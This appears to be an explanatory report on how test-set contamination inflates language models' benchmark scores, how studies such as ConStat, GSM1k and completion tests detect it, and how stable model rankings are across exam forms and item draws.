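In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch and mixed questions and answers from seven multiple-choice tests into the training text. Each planted question appeared between 4 and 144 times. They left out another 10,000 questions from the same tests, so the difference between the models' scores on planted and unplanted questions shows how much the exposure helped.

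| Model size (parameters) | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

When all four models saw 4 or 12 copies, every score rose but the larger models still scored higher. With 144 copies, all four scored about the same. Unequal exposure changes a ranking much more easily. With only four copies, the 350-million-parameter model scored 55.7% and overtook a model more than four times its size that had seen none.

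The same exposure doesn't raise every model's score by the same amount, though. Four copies added 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest model's. A difference-in-differences between the two would be about 10 points, which could be mistaken for evidence that only the larger model had seen the answers.

The gains fade if training continues on new text. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of the smallest model, then continued training for five times the standard amount of text for a model of that size. By the end, even 144 copies made no measurable difference. In OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, four copies raised scores by 17 points on average, but 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design with the smaller models' questions and found that the effect of 144 copies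 was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training, so the effect of heavy exposure may not fade completely.

This is only partly reassuring for past exams. Copies of a well-known exam are probably scattered throughout the training data, and Bordt and colleagues found that evenly spread copies raised scores the most. If a developer adds exam problems near the end of training, little new text follows to make the model forget them.

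### Which items gain most

Written solutions seem to need far more copies than multiple-choice answers to raise a model's score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions in the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. Ten copies made little difference, while about 100 produced a sharp rise. Bordt and colleagues' model of similar size had gained 11 points from four copies of multiple-choice questions. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast makes sense because a model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, while it can go wrong at any word of a memorized solution.

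Planted copies raised scores less on problems with longer solutions, and randomness in the model's answers made memorized solutions much less reliable. With 1,000 planted copies, raising the randomness from zero to a common setting cut scores by a factor of up to 40. Contamination may therefore be hard to detect in the long free-response answers in the AP Physics study. However, Schaeffer and colleagues' models could solve almost none of the problems without planted copies. A stronger model might remember only the key idea of a solution and work out the rest.

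The gains can be uneven, as an experiment with a more capable model shows. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model. One received extra training on 15,000 clean examples. Another received 10,000 clean examples plus three copies each of six complete tests, including both years of the AIME. The third received 1.2 million clean examples.

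| Extra training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 29.2% | 21.7% | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples and the tests | 40.0% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 62.5% | 60.0% | 61.2% |

Training on three copies of each problem raised the score by 11 points on the 2024 AIME and 18 on the 2025 AIME. The version trained on the answers shows no gap between the two years, while the version trained on 15,000 clean examples shows a gap of 7.5 points, so someone judging by the gap alone would have suspected the clean one. The contaminated version scored well below the version trained on 1.2 million clean examples in both AIME years, but above it on two of the other tests.

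### When old questions help with new ones

Comparing old and new exams assumes that leaked answers help only with the old questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues tested this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) by training Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on half of a test's questions and then scoring it on both halves.

On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, the model scored 66% before the extra training. Afterward it scored 88% on the questions it had trained on and 87% on the rest. Training on reworded copies raised scores as much as training on exact ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, training on exact copies raised scores by 17 points on the questions in the training half but only 2 on the others.

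The researchers also tested a lower level of contamination, based on how often they had found reworded MBPP questions in Olmo 3's real training data. They added four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR problems to a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 problems than versions trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the version trained without the copies got worse.

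If AP exams behave like MuSR, a model that trained on ten old exams would also do better on the next one, so the gap between its scores on old and new exams would understate how much the old ones had helped. This may not count as inflation, since students also improve by practicing on past exams. The gain is misleading if the model has become better at one exam's style of question but not at the subject. Spiesberger and colleagues checked for this with a separate set of detective puzzles, on which Olmo 3 didn't improve. But it scored close to random guessing both before and after training, so this is weak evidence. After training on reworded MBPP tasks, the model improved on another programming test, from 55% to 67%.

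### Answers in the prompt

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked for signs of exposure in the items instead of in a model's total score. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the properties of each item from many test-takers' answers. In its three-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

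where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The guessing factor, c, is the chance that someone with very little ability would still get the item right. On a multiple-choice item with four options, it might be about 0.25.

Zhuang and colleagues split three tests in half and put answers or hints for one half into the models' prompts. The exposed items had significantly higher guessing factors, which fits the formula, because the guessing factor c is the chance that even a very weak model answers correctly. For example, if a = 1, c = 0 and an item's difficulty is two units above a model's ability, the model has a 12% chance of answering correctly. If a leaked answer raises c to 0.5, the chance becomes 56%, and even much weaker models get the item right about half the time.

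In principle, an evaluator could use this method to check whether items on old exams look easier to guess than those on new ones. This would require results from many models, because guessing factors are hard to estimate from a few test-takers. Each item has a single guessing factor for all models, so an answer that leaked to only one model would hardly change it. A model can also read an answer in its prompt much more easily than it can recall one from training, so exposure in training may leave a weaker sign. The experiment doesn't show whether the exposure changed the models' ranking.

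### GSM1k, a copy of a school mathematics test

Researchers can also leave the training data alone and write a new test that resembles the old one as closely as possible. An influential early example from image recognition is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues made a new test set by repeating the process that had produced ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly harder images, not to models adapting too closely to the old test.

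*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did the same for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The researchers hired people to write GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. The researchers then selected problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

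The new problems closely resembled the old ones from GSM8k in three checks. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems, compared with 4.36 new ones. Two language models from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets.

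The two tests are matched much more carefully than successive exam years are, but some uncertainty remains. If the timed results were independent, their published spread implies a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.8 problems on the difference between the two averages. The true average number of problems people solve in 15 minutes could therefore be half a problem lower on the new test, which would make it about a tenth harder.

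Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Luck in the choice of items is unlikely to explain the largest drops. If a model scores 70% on two tests of about 1,200 items each, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, compared with 11.8 for two 30-item exams. A harder test also can't explain why the Phi and Mistral families scored consistently lower on GSM1k while most leading models scored about the same on both tests and several Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

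These uneven drops can change a ranking. A model that led another by less than 8 points on GSM8k falls behind if it loses 8 points and the other loses none. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

A model can also score lower on a new test without having memorized the old one. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce the exact text of GSM8k, as a rough sign of exposure. Models with a higher likelihood tended to show larger drops on the new test, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had found a few GSM8k problems in its training data, scored almost as high on the new test. Math-Shepherd, another mathematics model, scored much lower on it, although it was relatively unlikely to reproduce the GSM8k text.

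Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8k. Choosing a version this way is also contamination, but it is less clear whether training on similar problems counts, as the MuSR results show.

The best models' scores fell only slightly, which is also hard to interpret. These models may have learned to solve such problems without relying on leaked answers, or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score showed no sign of falling. A ceiling effect could also hide contamination, since the top models scored above 95% on GSM8k.

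### ConStat

Zhang and colleagues could compare scores directly only because they had matched the two tests so closely. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, developed a method that also works when one test is harder. It resembles MathArena's comparison with human contestants, but uses other models to measure the difference in difficulty:

1. Choose a reference test that measures the same skill as the suspect test, and give both to about 20 reference models.
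2. Pair the highest score on one test with the highest on the other, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. Draw a smooth curve through the pairs.
3. Use the curve to turn the suspect model's reference score into an expected score on the suspect test.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one. Repeat the calculation with random samples of the models and items to see how much of the difference could be luck.

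In the researchers' example, a model scores 60% on the reference test. The suspect test is harder, so the curve predicts a score of 37%, but the model scores 72%, which is 35 points higher than predicted.

To check ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues trained 61 models on test questions or reworded versions of them. ConStat detected 98% of these models when the reference test consisted of new questions of the same kind. The best competing method detected 71%, even with tuning that would be impossible in practice. ConStat's estimates of the excess in the models' scores were also close to the true values, which the researchers knew because they had trained the models on only half of each test.

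Among publicly released models, Mistral 7B had an excess of 8 points on GSM8k and Llama 3 70B an excess of almost 8 on a science test. Both were in the original group of reference models. If most reference models have trained on the suspect test, their shared advantage becomes part of the curve and ConStat can't detect it. The method therefore measures a model's advantage over the others, which is the part of contamination that can change a ranking, but it can't show whether the whole field's scores are too high.

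An unsuitable reference test can produce a large excess even when no answers have leaked. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8k than its result on MathQA, another mathematics test, would predict. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this has to do with the format. GSM8k lets a model reason in writing before it answers, while MathQA makes it choose an option immediately. Comparing AP Physics exams from before and after the 2025 redesign carries a similar risk.

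An evaluator could use ConStat on exam years by treating an old exam as the suspect test and a new one as the reference. Unlike a simple difference-in-differences, ConStat's curve allows for a harder exam to lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. Dekoninck and colleagues used up to 2,000 questions per test and found excesses of 3 to 8 points in most of the contaminated models. The main obstacle is that two 30-question exams are far too short to reveal differences that small.

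### Rewording the questions

Rewording a test keeps the mathematics the same, which avoids most of the problem of matching difficulty. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *MATHCONSTRUCT* on 121 problems adapted from mathematics competitions. The models had to construct an object, such as a grid of numbers with certain properties, and a program checked the result. GPT-4o reworded the problems, and twelve models tried both versions.

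Most models did about equally well on both. OpenAI's o1-mini was the exception, with scores that differed by 4.0 points and a 95% margin of error of 3.6. That would be significant if o1-mini had been the only model tested. But with twelve independent tests, at least one difference this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests, a difference would need to be about 5.2 points to be significant. The 4.0-point difference was also too small to change o1-mini's place in the ranking.

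The lack of a clear difference suggests that the models had not memorized the exact wording, but they may still have remembered a solution and recognized the problem in its new form. How much a reworded test reveals depends on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models lost their whole advantage when the wording or the numbers changed, while the larger models that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained on GSM8k kept much of theirs. Where the reworded test did detect inflated scores, new questions gave an estimated excess 2.3 times as large on average, which means the reworded test missed more than half of the inflation.

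Rewording works best as a check on one year's exam at a time. If a model scores ten points lower on the reworded 2024 exam than on the original, but loses nothing on the reworded 2025 exam, a difference in difficulty between the years can't explain the drop. If it loses nothing on either, leaked answers could still have raised its scores.

### Completing a question from a fragment

The most direct test of exposure is to give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it produces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question exactly, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

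The table shows how often three models, given the first 60% of a problem, completed the rest word for word. MATH-500 is a widely used set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, between the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. If the two exams were equally familiar to the model, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in forty. Because the split does not reflect which exam was harder to solve, it is much better evidence than a gap in scores that the model had seen the 2024 exam.

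A model can sometimes guess the end of a problem it has never seen, especially when the missing part is short. When Wu and colleagues gave the models the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed 10% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release. Failure to complete a question is also weak evidence that a model never saw it, since the model may have learned the solution from a reworded copy.

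On MATH-500, knowing the question often meant knowing the answer too, though that isn't always the case. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

Wu and colleagues also used contamination to explain a puzzling result from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score rose even when the rewards were random. Random rewards brought no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic problems, so the researchers concluded that the training had helped the model retrieve memorized answers. This is weaker evidence than the completions, because long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics. The researchers also attributed much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 to the model learning the answer format.

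Completion tests show that models' exposure to the same exam can be very unequal, and Bordt and colleagues' results suggest that a ranking is most likely to change when it is. In a comparison of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama on the 2024 AIME, any help from leaked problems would probably favor Qwen. Completion tests don't measure how many points a model gained from its exposure, so they can't be used to correct a ranking.

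## How much a ranking depends on the questions drawn

A ranking can change with the questions even if no model has seen any of the answers. Researchers test how easily this happens by keeping the models fixed and redrawing the questions at random, giving some more weight than others, or switching to a different test.

### The item bootstrap

An evaluator with only one form can imitate new forms by redrawing items from it, a method known as the bootstrap. For an exam with 30 items, it works like this:

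1. Record every model's score on every item.
2. Draw 30 items at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will appear two or three times and others not at all.
3. Score and rank all the models on these 30 items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more.
5. For each model, drop the best 2.5% and the worst 2.5% of its ranks. The ranks that remain form its 95% interval.

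If an exam has questions with several parts, the evaluator should draw whole questions, because the parts are not independent.

In an earlier example, model A solved 24 of 30 items, model B solved 22, and their results differed on six. When the exam's questions are redrawn, B beats A about 15% of the time and ties another 12%, so A's lead is weak evidence that it would win on a new version of the exam.

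In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the bootstrap to 18 leading models, with 400 to 600 questions in each of three fields. The top three and bottom three models moved by at most one place, but the intervals for models in the middle covered four to six ranks. About half of the questions were open-ended prompts that another AI model scored, which makes the test less like an exam.

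The most informative 10% of questions gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. The other questions added little. All 18 models solved one of the programming tasks, for example, so it did not help rank them. Li and colleagues could identify the informative questions only after seeing the results, but the finding helps explain why short exams give unstable rankings. If most of the 30 questions are too easy or too hard for the models, the ranking depends on only a few.

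### Rank intervals from paired tests

For MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues calculated rank intervals differently, by comparing the models two at a time. Their paired permutation test takes two models' results on the same problems and gives each pair of results a 50% chance of being swapped. It then recalculates the gap between the models, and repeats this many times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the gaps after swapping, the difference is statistically significant.

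Counting the models that are significantly better or worse than a given model gives its rank interval. If, among 20 models, three are significantly better than it and five are significantly worse, its rank is between 4 and 15.

The table shows the 95% intervals for twelve models on 2025 competitions. Brown University runs BRUMO, and Carnegie Mellon runs CMIMC. The combined column also includes HMMT, for a total of 130 problems. Ranks go above 12 because the comparison included other models.

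| Model | Average score | All four competitions | AIME | BRUMO | CMIMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 1–4 | 1–9 | 1–17 | 1–4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.6% | 1–5 | 1–18 | 1–14 | 1–8 |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 1–5 | 1–16 | 1–12 | 2–8 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 89.3% | 1–7 | 1–18 | 1–17 | 1–7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.3% | 2–8 | 1–15 | 1–9 | 7–14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 4–9 | 4–22 | 3–21 | 2–8 |
| GLM 4.5 | 83.7% | 8–11 | 1–12 | 1–14 | 8–17 |
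| GPT OSS 20B | 80.4% | 11–16 | 2–18 | 7–25 | 8–17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 11–17 | 4–23 | 3–20 | 18–19 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.4% | 12–17 | 6–24 | 15–25 | 8–15 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 78.3% | 12–17 | 13–25 | 2–19 | 9–17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 12–17 | 8–25 | 1–17 | 10–18 |

Across all four competitions, the top six models are clearly separate from the bottom five. A single competition is much less informative. On BRUMO alone, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same rank interval, 1–17, although their averages over the four competitions are 14 points apart.

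Even these intervals are probably too narrow for predicting ranks on new problems. Each model answered every problem four times, and Balunovic and colleagues describe swapping answers between models one at a time, rather than swapping all four answers to a problem together. Suppose model A always solves five problems that model B always misses, B always solves one that A always misses, and their results on the other 24 are identical. Swapping single answers counts this as 20 wins against 4 and gives a p-value of 0.0015, while swapping whole problems counts it as 5 wins against 1 and gives a p-value of 0.22. The first result is convincing evidence that A is better on these 30 problems, but only the second accounts for the fact that another exam would have different problems.

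### Why these rankings look steadier than AP Physics 1

Balunovic and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC. They conclude that results from one competition carry over well to similar ones. In AP Physics 1, the average correlation between two exam years was only 0.09.

Much of this contrast comes from the choice of models. The MathArena models range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 3.3% on the AIME, to GPT-5, which scored 95.0%. Almost any mathematics exam would rank those two correctly. Among the twelve models in the table, the correlations fall to 0.59 between AIME and CMIMC, 0.63 between AIME and HMMT, and 0.71 between HMMT and CMIMC.

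The top four models are an even closer match for the AP study because their averages are within two points of each other. Their Kendall's W over the four competitions is 0.17, about the same as the 0.18 for AP Physics 1 and below the 0.25 that random rankings would average over four exams. Grok 4 did best of the four on HMMT and BRUMO but worst on CMIMC. MathArena can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but can't reliably rank the best ones.

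The topics on each exam don't explain these reversals in any simple way. Geometry was the only field where Grok 4 beat GPT-5, and it made up about the same share of HMMT (11 of 30 problems) and CMIMC (14 of 40). Yet Grok 4 led GPT-5 by four points on HMMT and trailed it by seven on CMIMC.

MathArena's averages are also more precise than the AP scores because they come from 130 problems with four answers each. An AP Physics 1 form has only four or five free-response questions, and each model probably answered them once.

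Redrawing the questions affects a ranking least when they are all of the same kind. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning about rules that have exceptions, using program-generated questions. Eight models answered 20 freshly drawn sets, and the intraclass correlation between sets was 0.949, with a 95% interval of 0.938 to 0.963. This figure overstates how stable the ranking was, because the calculation also counts differences between types of task as consistent variation. The sets also came from the same program at the same easy setting, while real exams can change topics and question styles from year to year.

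A technical failure can also look like a change in ability. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 92.5% on the AIME but 45.8% on BRUMO, where its rank interval was 32–32, or last place. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that tool limits and connection failures can greatly affect a model's score. If that happened here, the narrow interval would show only that the model's result was clearly worse than the others'.

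### More runs on the same questions

Repeating an exam makes a model's score on those items more precise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. Averaging ten runs, the minimum they recommend, sharply reduced the variation.

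The reported standard deviation is 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is probably the distance between the best and worst runs. With 30 independently answered problems, the standard deviation can't be much above 9 points, even when variation is largest, which is when the model has a 50% chance on every problem. A 15-point range over 20 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points.

For a model that scores 30%, the standard error from a single run is 8.4 points. If run-to-run noise contributes 4 points, the choice of questions contributes 7.4, because their squares add up to the square of the total. Averaging ten runs reduces the noise to 1.3 points but doesn't change the error from the choice of questions, so the total falls only to 7.5.

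Repeating runs helps more when two models answer the same questions. On MATH-500, Wang found that the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much as run-to-run noise to the standard error of the gap between two models. If it contributes exactly half as much, averaging ten runs instead of one cuts the standard error by nearly half. Further runs would help little, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

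The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives results for every AIME year from 1983 to 2025, with five runs per model. Scores varied widely between years, and most models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams than on others. The 1994 problems had been public for three decades, so an exam doesn't have to be new to produce such a drop. Since most models did badly in the same years, much of the variation probably came from differences between years that affected the models in similar ways.

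### Models with nearly equal scores

Models with close scores can switch ranks even on tests with thousands of items. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied openly available models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen. They looked for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when an item favors one family over another of equal ability.

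The researchers then scored the models on the half of each test's items with the least bias of this kind, keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty. They used one group of models to select the items and another to measure the effect. They also scored the models on random halves with the same mix.

The table shows how often the order reversed for pairs of models from different families that scored within one point of each other on the full test.

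| Test | Random half | Least biased half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 18.5% | 47.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 25.2% | 42.1% |
| MMLU | 16.3% | 40.7% |
| HellaSwag | 11.4% | 30.9% |
| WinoGrande | 34.7% | 33.8% |

On four of the five tests, the least biased items reversed the order of model pairs far more often than random items did. On MMLU-Pro, scores on the full test were barely better than chance at predicting which of two nearly tied models would lead on the less biased half. On WinoGrande, the least biased items reversed the order no more often than random ones, but even random halves reversed a third of the pairs.

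Across the whole ranking, only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families reversed, so an overall correlation can be very high even when the comparison someone cares about is close to a guess. The random halves also understate the risk, because all their items come from the full test, whereas a new exam form would share none of those items. On a 30-item exam, a one-point gap is less than a third of one item.

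No model family gained consistently across the tests, so the reversals aren't evidence that the usual tests favor one developer. Nearly tied models from the same family also swapped places more often than expected, which suggests that part of the effect is unrelated to family.

The size of a rank interval also depends on what the evaluator treats as the sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) used results from 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered 100 questions per subject, with 100 different prompts for each question.

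Every model has a clear place in the ranking if its 570,000 answers count as independent. When the 57 subjects count as the sample instead, the average scores stay the same, but the intervals overlap and three different models could be in fourth place. This second calculation allows for the possibility that a test of other subjects would favor other models. Prompts mattered less than subjects. The intervals stayed narrow even when the researchers treated 57 randomly chosen prompts as the sample.

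The equivalent for past exams is to treat each year as one observation, as Paul and colleagues did when they ranked the models within each AP year.

A difference can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and treating models as equivalent if their scores differ by no more than that.

### Measured shares of the variation

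Generalizability theory can show whether more items would make a ranking more reliable. For tests that use another AI model as the judge, Anand gives the highest reliability that a single judge can reach:

maximum reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × judge))

The formula does not include the number of items. If a judge prefers one model's style, having it score more answers only measures that preference more precisely. For MT-Bench, the maximum was 0.600 when the possible judges included weak and outdated models, and 0.798 when they included only six current ones.

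The same formula gives the maximum for a single exam year, with V(model × year) in place of V(model × judge).

Changing the method of judging can also help. When the judge compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, the maximum rose to 0.986. But this introduced another bias, as models won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

Reliability can be low because the tests measure different things. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four sets of questions about social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models answered directly and through three kinds of software that organize a task into steps. The generalizability coefficient, which measures how reliable an overall safety ranking from these tests would be, was 0.251. Its 95% interval ran from 0.000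 to 0.879, so the ranking could be worthless or quite reliable.

This interval is too wide to tell us how many tests we would need. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 48 similar tests at 0.251 but only three at 0.879. At zero, no number of tests would be enough. The formula also assumes that the tests are interchangeable, but a model can be truthful and still refuse too often. Some of the disagreement between tests therefore reflects real differences in what they measure, which an average would hide.

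Gringras also reports that the choice of test explained 15.1% of the variation in results, compared with 0.5% for the software around the model. The first figure is of little use for judging how stable a ranking is, because a test that is harder for every model, like a harder exam year, can lower all the scores without changing their order.

### Linking models that took different forms

Developers release new models after old exams have gone out of use, so two models may never take the same form. Item response theory can still compare them if other models took both. It puts the models' abilities and the items' difficulties on one scale. The two-parameter version leaves out the guessing factor in the earlier formula:

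P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its sharpness.

Suppose a reference model R scores 80% on the 2024 exam and 60% on the 2025 exam. Model C took only the 2024 exam and scored 85%, while model D took only the 2025 exam and scored 70%. Assume that all questions within an exam are equally difficult and that all separate the models equally sharply. R's odds of answering a question correctly fell from 4 to 1.5, so a model's odds are about 2.7 times lower on the 2025 exam. D's odds on the 2025 exam were 2.3, which correspond to 6.2 on the 2024 exam, or a score of 86%. D therefore ranks slightly ahead of C, although its raw score was 15 points lower.

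The result depends heavily on R. If R had learned the answers to the 2024 exam, the 2025 exam would look harder than it was, and D would get too much credit. Using many reference models reduces the effect of any one model's peculiarities, but leaks that helped most of them would still distort the link.

Dekoninck and colleagues use item response theory for MathArena's overall ranking, because testing every model on every question would cost too much. They average a model's actual results with predictions for the questions it has not attempted. DeepSeek V4.1, for example, has no score on the September 2026 test of computer-checked proofs, so the ranking uses a prediction for that test.

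Such predictions usually assume that one ability explains a model's results on all the questions, which would put any two models in the same order on every test. MathArena's scores show that this assumption can fail. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.0% on research questions with a single answer and DeepSeek V4.1 scored 38.3%, but on the test of responding to false claims, Gemini scored 39.8% and DeepSeek 49.7%.

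Smaller departures from this assumption can matter too. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed 1,000 models and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in other subjects. Even so, picking the top 50 models by overall score would miss about 22% of the top 50 in science and mathematics.

The method makes other assumptions that past exams can violate:

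- **An item is equally difficult for all models of the same ability.** Leaked answers break this assumption, and so do the family differences that Zheng and Yang found.
- **Answers to different items are independent once ability is known.** Parts of the same free-response question often are not.
- **Guessing doesn't help.** The two-parameter formula gives a very weak model almost no chance on a hard item. In *DualEval*, GPT-4.1 had an estimated 4% chance of solving a number puzzle with four options, and its correct answer looked suspicious. Random guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time.

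The data don't fix the zero point or units of the ability scale, so ability estimates calculated separately for two exams can't be compared unless the exams share models or items. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, also found that a standard program failed to produce estimates for four of six large tests. They trace such failures to items that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong, which are common when strong models take old exams.

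### When all the answers have leaked

Redrawing questions from an exam can't reveal contamination that affects the whole exam. Suppose model A would score 70% on new questions but gets 95% on an old exam with 1,000 questions because it has learned the answers. Model B has not seen the exam and would score 85% on both. A's lead on the old exam is ten points, with a standard error of at most about 1.3, so A wins practically every redrawn exam, even though B would lead by 15 points on new questions of the same difficulty.

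Switching to another old exam doesn't help if A has learned those answers too. The two exams would produce the same ranking, and the high correlation would look like confirmation of it.

Checking individual answers for signs of leakage works better when only some of the answers have leaked. Li and colleagues changed up to 5% of results to imitate leaked answers, then looked for models that did better on a question than their estimated ability would predict. On questions with fixed answers, using estimates from the original data, this method ranked a changed result as more suspicious than an unchanged one over 99.5% of the time. These cases were easy to detect because the changes gave weak models correct answers to hard questions. The method was less sensitive with estimates from the altered data, because the false successes made the models look stronger and the questions easier. If a model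 has learned the whole exam, its inflated score looks like high ability, and only its results on questions it has not seen can reveal the inflation.
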